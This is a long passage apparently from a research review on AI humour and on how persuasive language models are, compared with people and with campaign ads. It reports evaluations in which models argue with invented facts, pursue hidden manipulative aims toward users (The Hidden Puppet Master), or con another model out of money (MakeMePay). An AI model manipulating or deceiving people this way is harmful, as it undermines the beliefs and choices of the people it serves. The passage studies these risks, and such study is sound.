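Models agree better with each other. In *HumorRank* (2026), two model judges each ranked nine systems by the jokes the systems wrote. The correlation between the rankings was 0.889, so the judges put 34 of the 36 pairs of systems in the same order. This makes the ranking repeatable, but the two models may simply share the same taste. When both jokes in a pair were funny, people agreed with a model judge about as well as they agreed with each other, though that level of agreement may be low.

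*Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025) tested models on Oogiri, a Japanese game in which players give funny answers to a prompt. The models often gave high scores to answers that had nothing to do with the prompt, which people scored very low. How researchers word the question may contribute to such errors. *Puns Lost in Translation* (2026) cites evidence that model judges tend to accept whatever a question assumes, and asking how funny a joke is assumes that the text is a joke.

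### Telling people that an AI wrote the joke

Joshi (2025), in *Evaluating Human Perception and Bias in AI-Generated Humor*, had people rate 25 jokes by Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a five-point scale. The average rating was 3.34 among people who didn't know the source and 2.93 among those who knew that an AI had written the jokes.

Joshi attributes the gap to bias against AI, but the two groups rated the first seven jokes almost equally (2.99 and 2.91), and the gap reached half a point only over the last seven (3.48 and 2.97). Bias would probably have affected the ratings from the first joke. Knowing the source may instead have stopped people from enjoying the jokes more as they went on, or one group may simply have been easier to amuse. The study divided 174 people into six groups of about 29. Its significance test seems to have treated the roughly 700 ratings in each group as if each came from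 a different person, which makes the result look much more certain than it is.

Participants who didn't know the source also guessed whether a person or an AI had written the jokes, and they were right 43% of the time. All the jokes they saw were written by the AI, so they mistook more than half for human work. Because they saw no human jokes, the result doesn't show whether they could tell the two apart.

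In the labelling experiment described earlier, naming an AI as the author did not significantly change how far messages moved people's opinions. Authorship may matter more for jokes, because part of the fun can be imagining the person telling them. Gorenz and Schwarz cite research in which people found the same written jokes funnier when they believed the comedian Chris Rock had told them.

How people respond to an AI's humour may also depend on how much they trust AI. *A funny companion* (2025) measured people's brain activity in response to humour they believed came from an AI. One late brain response was slightly stronger in people who considered AI trustworthy. This is only a correlation, and a stronger brain signal doesn't necessarily mean people were more amused.

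### What jokes do to trust

Jonas and Taddicken, in *Empathic, humorous, and…trustworthy?*, studied whether humour affects trust. They showed people in Germany a video of about nine and a half minutes in which a person asks a voice assistant about nutritional supplements. For the visuals, they used footage of IBM's Project Debater because few people would know it. They added jokes and empathetic remarks to the assistant's otherwise factual answers. Viewers rated the assistant's trustworthiness second by second on a slider from 0 to 100.

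The 36 people in the laboratory gave an average rating of 66. After every joke the average fell to between 33 and 39, then quickly recovered. Ratings were highest, at up to 81, when the assistant named its sources, qualified a statement or explained the risks of supplements. One empathetic remark coincided with a smaller fall, to 51, but the other empathetic remarks had no noticeable effect.

The researchers repeated the study online with 503 people and found smaller falls. They also sorted these viewers into four groups by how their ratings moved:

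| Share of viewers | General level of trust | Response to the jokes |
|---|---|---|
| 44.3% | Moderate | Fell to about 61 or 62 after three jokes |
| 30.4% | Moderate | Fell to between 43 and 48 after every joke |
| 18.5% | High | No noticeable fall |
| 6.8% | Very low | Fell to about 16 after two jokes |

In interviews, some people called the jokes unprofessional or put on. They felt that doctors and scientists should be serious about such subjects, and one person thought the assistant was joking to win their trust. Another had lowered the slider because the jokes didn't fit, even though the information seemed trustworthy, so the slider recorded some annoyance as well as distrust.

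Every viewer saw the same video, so the study can't show whether people would have trusted the assistant more without the jokes. The quick recoveries suggest any harm was brief. The jokes were light asides that didn't explain supplements, and one interviewee thought humour tied to the explanation could help.

It is also unclear whether people object to jokes about health advice in general or only to jokes from machines. Jonas and Taddicken cite American studies in which humour made human scientists seem more likeable and more expert. They also cite research on hotel services, where humour could make an artificial assistant seem friendlier but not necessarily more trustworthy.

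How well a joke works may also depend on how serious the situation is. *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology* (2026) proposes an experiment in which robots make mistakes and then apologise with a joke. The researchers expect the joke to repair trust better after a small mistake than after a serious one, when it could seem to make light of the problem.

### Whether a funny chatbot persuades better

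Humour could make a chatbot more persuasive. People may like a funny chatbot more and talk to it for longer, and someone enjoying a joke may be less inclined to look for objections. *When a Story Feels Like Mine* (Quan, Olalere and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that stories reduce counterarguing by absorbing readers. Jokes might do the same, but that evidence concerns stories, and a badly timed joke can break someone's concentration.

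However, Quan and colleagues cite research in which humour made a problem seem less serious or led people to discount the message. A smoker who laughs at a joke about lung disease, for example, may not take the warning seriously. Jokes also leave a persuader less room for facts.

The most encouraging result comes from a ten-day randomised trial of an exercise chatbot, reported in *Can a Funny Chatbot Make a Difference?* (Sun, Teljeur and colleagues, 2024). The 66 participants had a humorous chatbot, a plain one or none. According to Quan and colleagues, the humorous chatbot increased physical activity by making people more engaged. But each group had only about 22 people, and participants reported their own activity in daily questionnaires. Those who enjoyed the chatbot may have exercised more, or may just have overstated how much they exercised.

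Quan and colleagues found no such benefit in their experiment with 31 people aged 61 to 82. GPT-4o-mini wrote stories in which someone struggles with a healthy habit, such as regular walking, and finds a small strategy that helps. Each participant read two humorous stories and two non-humorous ones, and one of each kind matched the participant's own difficulties. A separate group of raters scored the humorous versions about two points funnier on a scale from 0 to 10.

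Humour made no significant difference to how much participants empathised with the narrator or how relevant and authentic they found the story. Its estimated effects were all slightly negative, between −0.10 and −0.19 points on a seven-point scale. Matching the story to the participant's difficulties raised its relevance rating by 0.58 points. Average ratings were between 5.8 and 6.7 out of 7, which left little room for humour to improve them.

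Some participants liked the jokes. One found a humorous story fun to read but felt more empathy for the narrator of a serious one, whose situation was more familiar. Another enjoyed the humour in the first story but then tired of the style. A third thought the cleverness in some stories was forced.

Neither experiment measured whether humour changes opinions. The participants in the exercise trial reported what they did, and the older readers rated stories but didn't say whether they meant to follow the advice. The eight strategies in the 2025 *Science* study by Hackenburg and colleagues didn't include humour. A direct test would give people the same argument with and without jokes, compare how much their opinions changed and ask what objections they thought of.

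## How the quality of an argument is judged

People call an argument good for at least three reasons. It may be sound, meaning its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. It may seem convincing to readers, or it may change people's minds. An argument that uses an invented statistic, for example, can change minds without being sound. Researchers have measured all three in AI systems, so a finding that a model argues as well as people do means little unless the reader knows which one they measured.

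### A taxonomy of argument quality

Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, combined theories going back to Aristotle into a taxonomy with three parts. The logical part is cogency. An argument is cogent if its premises are reasonable to believe, are relevant to the conclusion and together support it well enough. The taxonomy uses this standard instead of soundness, which is stricter, because people can rarely prove the premises of an everyday argument. The rhetorical part is effectiveness, or whether the argument persuades its audience. The dialectical part is reasonableness, or whether the argument helps settle the disagreement in a way the audience can accept.

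Here is an invented argument about a town library:

> The library should open on Sundays. People who work all week have no other chance to visit, and when it opened one Sunday last June, 400 people came. Only someone who hates books could object.

The table applies the taxonomy's eleven detailed qualities to it.

| Part | Quality | What to ask | The library argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical | Local acceptability | Are the premises reasonable to believe? | The council can check the 400 visitors, but many workers could come on Saturday |
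| Logical | Local relevance | Do the premises bear on the conclusion? | Yes, except for the remark about hating books |
| Logical | Local sufficiency | Do they give it enough support? | No, one Sunday may have been unusual |
| Rhetorical | Credibility | Does the writer seem worth believing? | The figure helps and the insult hurts |
| Rhetorical | Emotional appeal | Do the emotions make the audience more open? | Supporters may enjoy the insult, but it will annoy the undecided |
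| Rhetorical | Clarity | Is the language plain and to the point? | Yes |
| Rhetorical | Appropriateness | Does the style suit the issue? | An insult is too much for a question about opening hours |
| Rhetorical | Arrangement | Does everything come in the right order? | Yes, the reasons follow the proposal |
| Dialectical | Global acceptability | Would the audience accept these points and the way the writer puts them? | Opponents would not |
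| Dialectical | Global relevance | Does it help to settle the issue? | The visitor figure does |
| Dialectical | Global sufficiency | Does it answer the obvious objections? | No, it ignores the cost of staff |

A single quality score would not show that the writer could easily improve this argument by deleting the last sentence and adding a figure for staff costs.

### How far experts agree

Wachsmuth and colleagues had three experts score 320 short texts from online debate sites, on issues such as whether to ban plastic water bottles. They scored each text from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on the eleven qualities, the three parts and overall quality. In an earlier trial, seven people agreed so little that the researchers rewrote the guidelines.

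Even with the new guidelines, all three experts gave the same score only 17% to 45% of the time, depending on which quality they were scoring. At least two of them agreed 87.5% to 98% of the time, but at least two would match 78% of the time if each picked one of the three scores at random (1 − 6/27). For one text in favour of the bottle ban, the experts gave scores of 1, 2 and 3 for effectiveness.

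Hardly any of the texts dealt with objections. All three experts recognised 304 of the texts as arguments. Of these, 231 got the lowest score for global sufficiency and only one got the highest. The writer of that argument opposed the ban and answered the worry about plastic waste by pointing to compostable bottles.

The same experts scored the texts for cogency and effectiveness, and the two scores were highly correlated (0.81). This may not mean that well-reasoned arguments persuade people, because nobody measured whether the texts changed a reader's mind. An expert who likes the reasoning may just assume that other people will like it too.

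*Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* later applied scores of this kind to a much larger collection of texts from question-and-answer, debate and review forums. Wachsmuth (2020), in *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, tested whether software could predict the scores from the text alone. It predicted most of them moderately well, but the rhetorical scores seemed hardest to predict. A length bias in the scored texts also made it harder to tell whether the software was measuring quality or only length.

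### Ratings and pairwise comparisons

On rating scales, some people give much higher marks than others, as the professional joke writers did. Researchers can avoid this problem by showing people two arguments and asking which is more convincing, since strict and generous readers both have to choose one.

To turn many such choices into a ranking, researchers often use the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each argument a score, *s*, and assumes that the chance of argument *i* beating argument *j* depends only on the gap between their scores:

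P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

Suppose argument A scores 1.2 and argument B scores 0.7. The gap is 0.5, so A should win about 62% of comparisons with B, because 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)) = 1 / (1 + 0.607) = 0.62. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Researchers use a computer to find the scores that best fit readers' choices. They don't need to compare every pair. If A beats B 62% of the time and B beats C 62% of the time, A's score is 1 higher than C's, so A should beat C 73% of the time. The method can fail when readers value different things in different pairs. If most readers prefer A to B for its evidence, B to C for its tone and C to A for its brevity, no set of scores can reproduce their choices.

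Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. This means no particular score marks the point where arguments start to change minds, and the top-ranked argument may persuade nobody.

### Anthropic's test of opinion change

*Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (Anthropic, April 2024) measured how much arguments changed readers' opinions. The researchers chose 28 issues on which few people have firm views, such as ethical guidelines for space exploration, and wrote two opposing claims about each. For each of the 56 claims, three people each wrote an argument of about 250 words, and the most persuasive writer earned a bonus. Claude models wrote arguments of about the same length. Each reader rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading one argument. An argument's score was the average change among its three readers.

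The human arguments had the highest average score, but their lead over Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, was not statistically significant. Newer models scored higher than older ones. Most readers' opinions shifted by one point or not at all.

As a control, some readers saw arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and their ratings barely changed. This makes random clicking an unlikely explanation for the main results. But it's a poor test of whether readers changed their ratings to please the researchers, because someone who would politely add a point of support for space ethics would still not deny that water freezes at 0°C.

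Each model's score was an average over four prompts, one of which allowed it to make up facts and sources. That prompt was the most persuasive overall, although allowing models to lie didn't make them more persuasive in the 2025 *Science* study. Averaging its results with those of weaker prompts probably made the models look less persuasive than they could be. The human writers weren't experts in persuasion, and all of the models are now long out of date.

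### OpenAI's test with arguments from Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. One post argued that guests should take their shoes off by default. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster awards it a "delta".

OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), the safety report for its reasoning model o1, describes a test based on this forum. OpenAI collected posts and persuasive human replies, and had its models write replies to the same posts. It did not publish its models' replies on the forum, unlike other researchers, who secretly published theirs. Human evaluators graded the human and AI replies from 1 to 5 for persuasiveness, in 3,000 evaluations. OpenAI then calculated the chance that a random reply by the model was graded higher than a random human reply, and called this the model's percentile.

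GPT-4o, o1 and two other OpenAI models all scored at roughly the 80th to 90th percentile of humans. OpenAI set the threshold for clearly superhuman performance above the 95th percentile.

A delta means that someone changed their mind, but OpenAI's evaluators had not written the posts and only graded how persuasive the replies seemed. A percentile shows how often one side wins, not by how much. If every human reply earned a 3.0 and every AI reply a 3.1, the AI would be at the 100th percentile with almost no advantage. Careless grading instead pulls every percentile towards 50. In a Bradley-Terry model, an 80% win rate corresponds to a gap of 1.4 and a 95% win rate to a gap of 2.9, so careless graders could keep even an excellent persuader below OpenAI's threshold.

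OpenAI also ran pairwise comparisons of short political messages written as social media posts. A version of o1 without its safety training won 47.1% of comparisons with GPT-4o, a gap of only −0.12. OpenAI excluded the released version of o1 because that model refused to write the messages.

OpenAI rated o1's persuasion risk "Medium", and the *GPT-4.5 system card* gives GPT-4.5 the same rating. A higher rating after safety measures would have barred the company from releasing either model. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks it rates in this way. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will track risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irreversible. OpenAI didn't explain which of these conditions persuasion failed to meet. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics singled out the removal of persuasion.

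Google DeepMind (2026), which does cover harmful manipulation in its framework, describes its threshold as exploratory.

### Model judges

Human evaluators are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a model as the judge instead. They give it an argument and a list of criteria and ask for a score, or show it two arguments and ask which is more convincing. To check the judge, they have people assess some of the same arguments and calculate how closely its answers match theirs. They also need to know how well people agree with each other, because even a good judge will often differ from individual readers when readers are divided.

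Evidence is mixed on how well models' judgements of persuasiveness match people's. When Anthropic tried to automate its 2024 test, the models' scores did not correlate well with people's. Jones and Bergen cite research from the same year in which the two were fairly well correlated. Training models on people's behaviour may help. Noels and colleagues describe a reward model trained on records of whether debtors had repaid, whose scores agreed closely with experts' ratings.

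Model judges also have known biases. They may favour the longer argument, the one they read first or the one closest to their own style. Researchers can show each pair in both orders, discard any verdict that changes, and compare arguments of equal length. Using a judge from another company gives some protection against a model favouring its own writing, but not against biases that models share. Anthropic suspected that its own attempt at model judging failed because of self-preference and sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever it reads, but it didn't test either explanation.

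Confident delivery can also mislead a judge. Noels and colleagues cite an experiment in which a confident, well-phrased argument led model judges to pick an answer they could have recognised as false.

### Whether models can predict a change of mind

A stricter check compares the judge's scores with changes in people's beliefs. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the US and the UK ask GPT-4o for everyday advice. In some conditions the model had a hidden aim, either harmful or well-meaning. Before and after the chat, people rated a related statement from 0 to 100. For example, those who asked whether to start investing rated the statement that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments.

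Shen and colleagues then used GPT-4o to score the conversations on several existing tests for manipulative or deceptive language. Only one score, a general rating of persuasiveness from 1 to 5, was related to how far people's beliefs moved, and the correlation was only 0.137. This matches what Akbulut and colleagues found when they counted manipulative cues.

Asking for a prediction worked better. The researchers gave four models the conversation and the person's first rating, and asked them to predict the second. The correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 0.46 for GPT-4o. All four models were old by 2026, so newer ones may well do better.

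Despite a correlation of 0.46, GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 14.3 points. Predicting no change for everybody would have been only slightly worse, with an average error of about 16 points, because people's ratings moved up or down by about that much on average. Llama 3.1 70B was off by an average of 16.6 points. Some of the correlation may also come from people's first ratings rather than the conversation, since a person who starts at 95 can hardly go up.

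Adding people's demographics and personality scores clearly helped only DeepSeek-V3.1, whose correlation rose to 0.42. Personal information helped persuaders in the *Science* study similarly little.

### Following a belief through a conversation

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) studied when in a conversation people change their minds. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, they had people in the US rate their agreement with a statement, such as "Social media are making people stupid", after every message from GPT-5. In the standard version, GPT-5 had four turns to argue about the statement.

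The researchers sorted 84 people into two groups by how their ratings moved. On average, the 44 people in the first group ended about 4 points closer to GPT-5's position, and the 40 in the second ended about 44 points closer. The second group moved a long way early on and then part of the way back, which just two ratings per person would not have shown. The average for all 84 people is about 23 points, which describes neither group well. The split doesn't prove that there are two kinds of listener, because the sorting method produces however many groups the researchers ask for. Repeated questions may also have encouraged people to keep their answers steady.

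Another model, GPT-5.1, scored the persuader's messages for appeals to logic, emotion and authority. Across 32 of the conversations, people's views shifted less when the messages relied more on authority, as in "an ER doctor told me" (p = .048). The same pattern appeared in 750 debates from the experiment by Salvi and colleagues. Appeals to logic and emotion had no clear link to how much views shifted. But the appeals were not randomly assigned, and a persuader may turn to authority because the listener is already resisting.

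### Simulated listeners

Some researchers also replace the listener with a model. In MakeMePay, another test in the o1 system card, o1 played a con artist and GPT-4o played someone who had just received $100. The released version of o1 got a payment in 27% of 1,000 conversations but only 4% of the total money, so the average payment was about $15. OpenAI can repeat the game easily, but GPT-4o had no real money to lose, and a person might be easier or harder to fool. Noels and colleagues cite a study in which simulations of users predicted that personalised chatbots would strongly encourage environmentally friendly behaviour, but the chatbots did not change real people's behaviour significantly more than ordinary ones did.

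Moore and colleagues tested simulated listeners with a persuader that simply declared, at every turn, that the statement under discussion was true or that it was false, which shouldn't persuade anyone. When an ordinary model played the listener, these assertions moved its rating further than GPT-5's real arguments did, by an average of 0.076 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one conversation about internet censorship, the listener's rating started at 0.027 and rose to 0.030 after GPT-5's arguments, but to 0.92 after bare assertion.

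The researchers built a different kind of listener, which keeps its beliefs in a small network. In such a network, the belief that short videos reduce attention spans can support the belief that social media are making people stupid. The listener handles each message in three steps:

1. A language model splits the message into separate claims and marks which beliefs each claim affects and how strongly.
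2. A program raises or lowers the probability of those beliefs, which also changes the probability of the beliefs they support.
3. A language model writes a reply that fits the updated beliefs.

This listener moved less in response to bare assertion than to GPT-5's arguments.

The choice of listener also changed which persuader looked best. Moore and colleagues ranked bare assertion against five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. Bare assertion came last with the new listener, second with the ordinary listener, and first with an ordinary listener whose prompt described the belief network. A developer who trained a chatbot to persuade either of the ordinary listeners could end up with one that just repeats itself.

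It is less clear that the new listener behaves like a person. GPT-5.4 rated the new listener's conversations an average of 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real people and about 64 for the two ordinary listeners, but no human judges checked these scores. The researchers also compared each simulated listener's belief changes with those of real people who had started with similar beliefs. The average error was 0.143 for the new listener and 0.145 for both of the others.

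## AI persuaders compared with human persuaders and campaign advertising

Showing whether AI changes people's minds better than other people do requires real listeners, although simulated ones can rank persuaders cheaply. Researchers who pooled the studies available up to May 2025 found AI and humans about equally persuasive. In the newest studies, AI has been more persuasive than ordinary people, champion debaters, professional fundraisers and campaign advertisements.

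### An average of seven studies

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* combined 12 estimates from seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that compared language models directly with human persuaders. On average, AI was 0.02 standard deviations more persuasive than people, measured by Hedges' g, which corrects for small samples. The 95% interval, from −0.05 to 0.09, excludes a large average advantage for either side.

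The individual results varied a lot, though, and about 76% of the variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. This is unsurprising, since the studies had little in common. One was the quiz in which Liu and colleagues found Claude more persuasive than paid people. Others compared propaganda or vaccination messages written by GPT-3 with human versions. Seven of the 12 estimates came from single written messages, and five came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old in May 2025. The average is therefore a poor guide to how persuasive a current model can be in conversation.

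The researchers tested whether the type of model, the topic, or the format (a single message or a conversation) explained the variation between studies. None made a significant difference when tested alone. When analysed together, the three factors explained 82% of the variation, and conversations favoured AI by 0.49 SD more than single messages did. But this analysis fitted six parameters to 12 estimates, and the researchers warn that it may fit the noise. That may be why GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 came out more persuasive than GPT-4 with the other factors held constant.

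*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) attributes AI's lead in later studies to stronger models and live conversation. That is probably right, but the newer experiments support it better than the meta-analysis does.

### Amateurs, tournament winners and champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Hackenburg and colleagues, describes the most thorough contest between AI and human persuaders. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. They released the results in June 2026, and the November revision includes a follow-up several months after the conversations.

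In the first experiment, listeners rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions. Software randomly assigned each listener to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control conversation with an AI about something non-political. All conversations were typed, and nobody told the listeners whether their partner was human. They could leave after two turns, but across the three experiments on policy the typical conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes.

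The AI persuaders were leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. All of them were told to give facts and evidence, the instruction that had worked best in the 2025 *Science* study.

The human persuaders came from three groups: randomly selected laypeople, people who had won through a four-round online persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including some who had competed at world championships. To give the experts a fair chance, the researchers had the debaters choose their issues, research them in advance and hold about five practice conversations each, which took around an hour and a half. The debaters could also win bonuses of £1,000.

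The table shows the results in points on the 0 to 100 scale, measured against the control conversations.

| Human persuaders | Number of people | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

More skilled people were clearly more persuasive. The tournament winners moved opinions about 50% more than the random laypeople did, and the debaters did slightly better than the winners. But the AI's lead over the debaters (4.6 points) was larger than the debaters' lead over the laypeople (3.6 points).

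A group's average can hide an unusually persuasive individual, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how much individual persuaders differed. The standard deviation within a group was only about 0.7 points. A debater two standard deviations above the average would therefore shift opinions by 9.7 points, about three points less than the AI. The analysis of debaters alone found no differences between individuals. Each debater had only about 18 conversations, so small differences would have been hard to detect, but a debater would have had to be far better than the rest to match the AI.

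The human persuaders might also have chosen the wrong approach. In 71% of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on facts, and the AI's lead over them was 6.0 points.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

In the second experiment, debaters used a coaching tool before they competed again. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review how persuasive their past conversations had been and see what the AI would have said at important moments. None of the human persuaders had previously received feedback on how much they had persuaded people.

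Hackenburg and colleagues also made some of the AI persuaders wait before each reply and capped the length of their messages. They did this because, in the first experiment, the debaters had averaged about 50 words per message and taken about a minute and a half to reply, while the AI had averaged 294 words and replied in less than a second.

The delay was easy to impose, but the models were bad at writing to a set length. Some kept overshooting the target and others undershot it. The researchers therefore reset each model's target every day so that its average would reach the debaters' average by the end:

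target for today = (debaters' average − share collected × model's average so far) / (1 − share collected)

Suppose the debaters' average is 51 words and a model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of its conversations. Its new target for the remaining 60% is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words, which would bring its overall average to 51.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
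|---|---|---|---|
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Limited AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | 0 |

The coached debaters still lost to the unrestricted AI but matched the limited one. The second experiment had no uncoached debaters, so it can't show how much the coaching helped, only that it wasn't enough to match the unrestricted AI. The limited AI was still persuasive, since even without its main advantage it did as well as some of the best debaters in the world after they had studied its methods.

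### Whether the number of claims explains the lead

An unrestricted AI writes far more text than a person in the same time, and Hackenburg and colleagues think it is more persuasive because this lets it make more claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and the limited AI made about 12.

The listeners' ratings of their partners fit this explanation. Limiting the AI lowered its ratings for argument strength and for how much people had learned by nearly 12 points each, on scales from 0 to 100. Ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell by only 6 or 7 points. People found the limited AI more human, but that didn't make up for the missing information.

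The researchers then compared 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. The average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness between the groups, and the relationship was about as strong among the human groups alone as among the AI groups. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the AI's lead shrank to 0.9 points when the limited AI was excluded. When it was included, people led by 1.4 points. Neither difference was statistically distinguishable from zero.

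This analysis counts claims on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling has the same effect. Going from 12 claims to 37 is about 1.6 doublings and was associated with a gain of 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points per doubling. In the 2025 *Science* study, each extra claim was associated with 0.30 points. At that rate, the 25 extra claims would have added 7.5 points rather than 4.2, so later claims in a conversation seem to add less than earlier ones.

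These results don't establish that the claims themselves persuaded people, because the limits on the AI changed three things at once: how much it wrote, how fast it replied and how many claims it made. Some listeners may have lost interest during a minute and a half of silence. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that long, rapid messages may also give people less opportunity to think of objections. When they analyzed the numbers of claims and words together, the number of claims was more strongly linked to persuasion. But they didn't randomly assign the number of claims, and listeners who are already being persuaded may stay for more turns and so hear more claims. A cleaner test would vary only the number of claims, while keeping message length and reply speed constant.

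Even if claims do matter, the data can't show why. Each claim might persuade people a little. A long list might be more likely to include the one claim that works on a particular listener. Or people might take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them.

The number of accurate claims accounted for 75% of the differences in persuasiveness between groups, compared with 89% for the number of all claims. If people were filtering out false claims, the number of accurate claims would probably be the better predictor. The researchers conclude that persuasion seems to depend on how many claims a speaker makes, whether or not they are true. The gap between 75% and 89% is suggestive at most, because the comparison involves only 13 groups and software judged the accuracy of the claims.

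The AI used fewer words like "completely" than the human persuaders did, so such words can't explain its lead here, although they accounted for part of Claude's lead in the quiz.

### Professional canvassers

Because debaters train to impress judges rather than the people a campaign needs to win over, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm for the third experiment. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations for various causes. The researchers paid the canvassers £140 an hour, gave them the issues a week in advance and offered prizes for the best results.

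The canvassers shifted opinions by 6.9 points, and the AI beat them by 5.9 points. The canvassers were about as persuasive as the amateurs who won the tournament in the first experiment. Either long canvassing experience adds little, or much of what canvassers learn doesn't work in a chat window.

### Donations to charity

The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus each listener chose to give to Save the Children after the conversation. The 18 human persuaders came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, the most persuasive model in the earlier experiments. The researchers told it to explain concretely what a donation would achieve, an approach that had worked well in their research on petitions.

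Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The share of people who donated was 6 percentage points higher after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave about 13 pence more.

According to the study's summary, the AI was "more than 3x more effective" than the canvassers. The finding that the AI did better is well supported, with a 95% interval for its lead of 11.3 to 18.1 pence. The multiple is much less certain because it depends on dividing by the canvassers' effect, which was small and could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. If that effect was 11 pence, the AI was about twice as effective.

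Listeners also rated their partners on seven tactics that might lead people to give, such as stirring their emotions or helping them plan when and how to donate. The AI scored higher on all seven, although the researchers had told it to use only one. The researchers suspect that people who feel convinced rate everything highly, so these ratings are a poor guide to why the AI did better. The AI also scored higher for empathy, so it is unlikely that people gave despite finding it cold.

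### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, the researchers invited all the listeners back. In the policy experiments, 2,782 people rated their opinions again, typically ten months after the conversation. The table shows the effects among the people who returned, in points on the 0 to 100 scale.

| Persuader | Straight after the conversation | At the follow-up | 95% interval at the follow-up |
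|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| People | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

About a seventh of the AI's effect remained, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. The AI still kept at least as large a share of its effect as the human persuaders did, although one might have expected opinions to revert faster after people heard so many claims they had no time to examine.

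When people received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they donated.

The researchers registered the main experiments in advance but not the follow-up, so they had more freedom in how to analyse the follow-up. People who had talked to the AI were about as likely to return for it as those who had talked to a person, so the remaining lead is less likely to be due to differences in who chose to answer.

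### Voters in three countries

People often hold their opinions about policies loosely, but most have firmer views about candidates. In December 2025, *Nature* published an experiment by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues in which chatbots tried to persuade voters before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland.

In a study described in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), more than 2,300 Americans discussed the 2024 presidential election with an AI over three rounds of messages. The AI argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers told it to be respectful, stick to facts and adapt its arguments to each person's stated political preferences. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

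Support for the AI's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 0-to-100 scale, and about a third of the increase remained a month later. The AI had more effect on people who opposed its candidate than on existing supporters, and it was more persuasive when it discussed policies instead of personalities. Of 27 strategies, supplying facts was among the strongest predictors of success, although claims for right-leaning candidates were considerably less accurate than those for left-leaning ones.

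The effects were much larger in Canada and Poland, at about 10 points, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The effect in the United States is more likely to have been small because almost every American had heard a great deal about Trump and Harris by the autumn of 2024 than because Americans are especially hard to persuade. In the same study, residents of Massachusetts moved by more than 10 points on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

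The researchers also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. David Rand, a senior author, told AFP that about one person in ten switched in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States (*Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters*, Free Malaysia Today, 2025). He added that intentions aren't the same as votes.

Vargiu and Nai compare these results with a realistic estimate of the effect of political advertising, a shift in vote choices of less than one percentage point. The comparison is imperfect because the advertising estimate counts changed votes, while the 2 to 3 points are an average movement along a scale. In heise's *AI chatbots can change political preferences more than election advertising*, Christian Hoffmann, a scholar of political communication at Leipzig, considers the shifts comparatively small and would not say that the participants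 had really changed their minds. His description fits the American average but not the one in ten Canadians and Poles who named a different choice.

Another weakness of the advertising figures is that they come from older experiments with different participants. A proper comparison would randomly assign people in the same study to a chatbot or an advertisement.

### Newer models against campaign advertisements

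Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared AI with campaign videos on one issue, whether to let illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state rate for college tuition. In August 2025, they had Americans chat with an AI that argued for the policy, watch a 30-to-60-second campaign video that argued for it, or watch an unrelated video. They then counted how many people supported the policy.

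The chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points and the campaign video raised it by 13.5, which puts the AI nearly seven points ahead.

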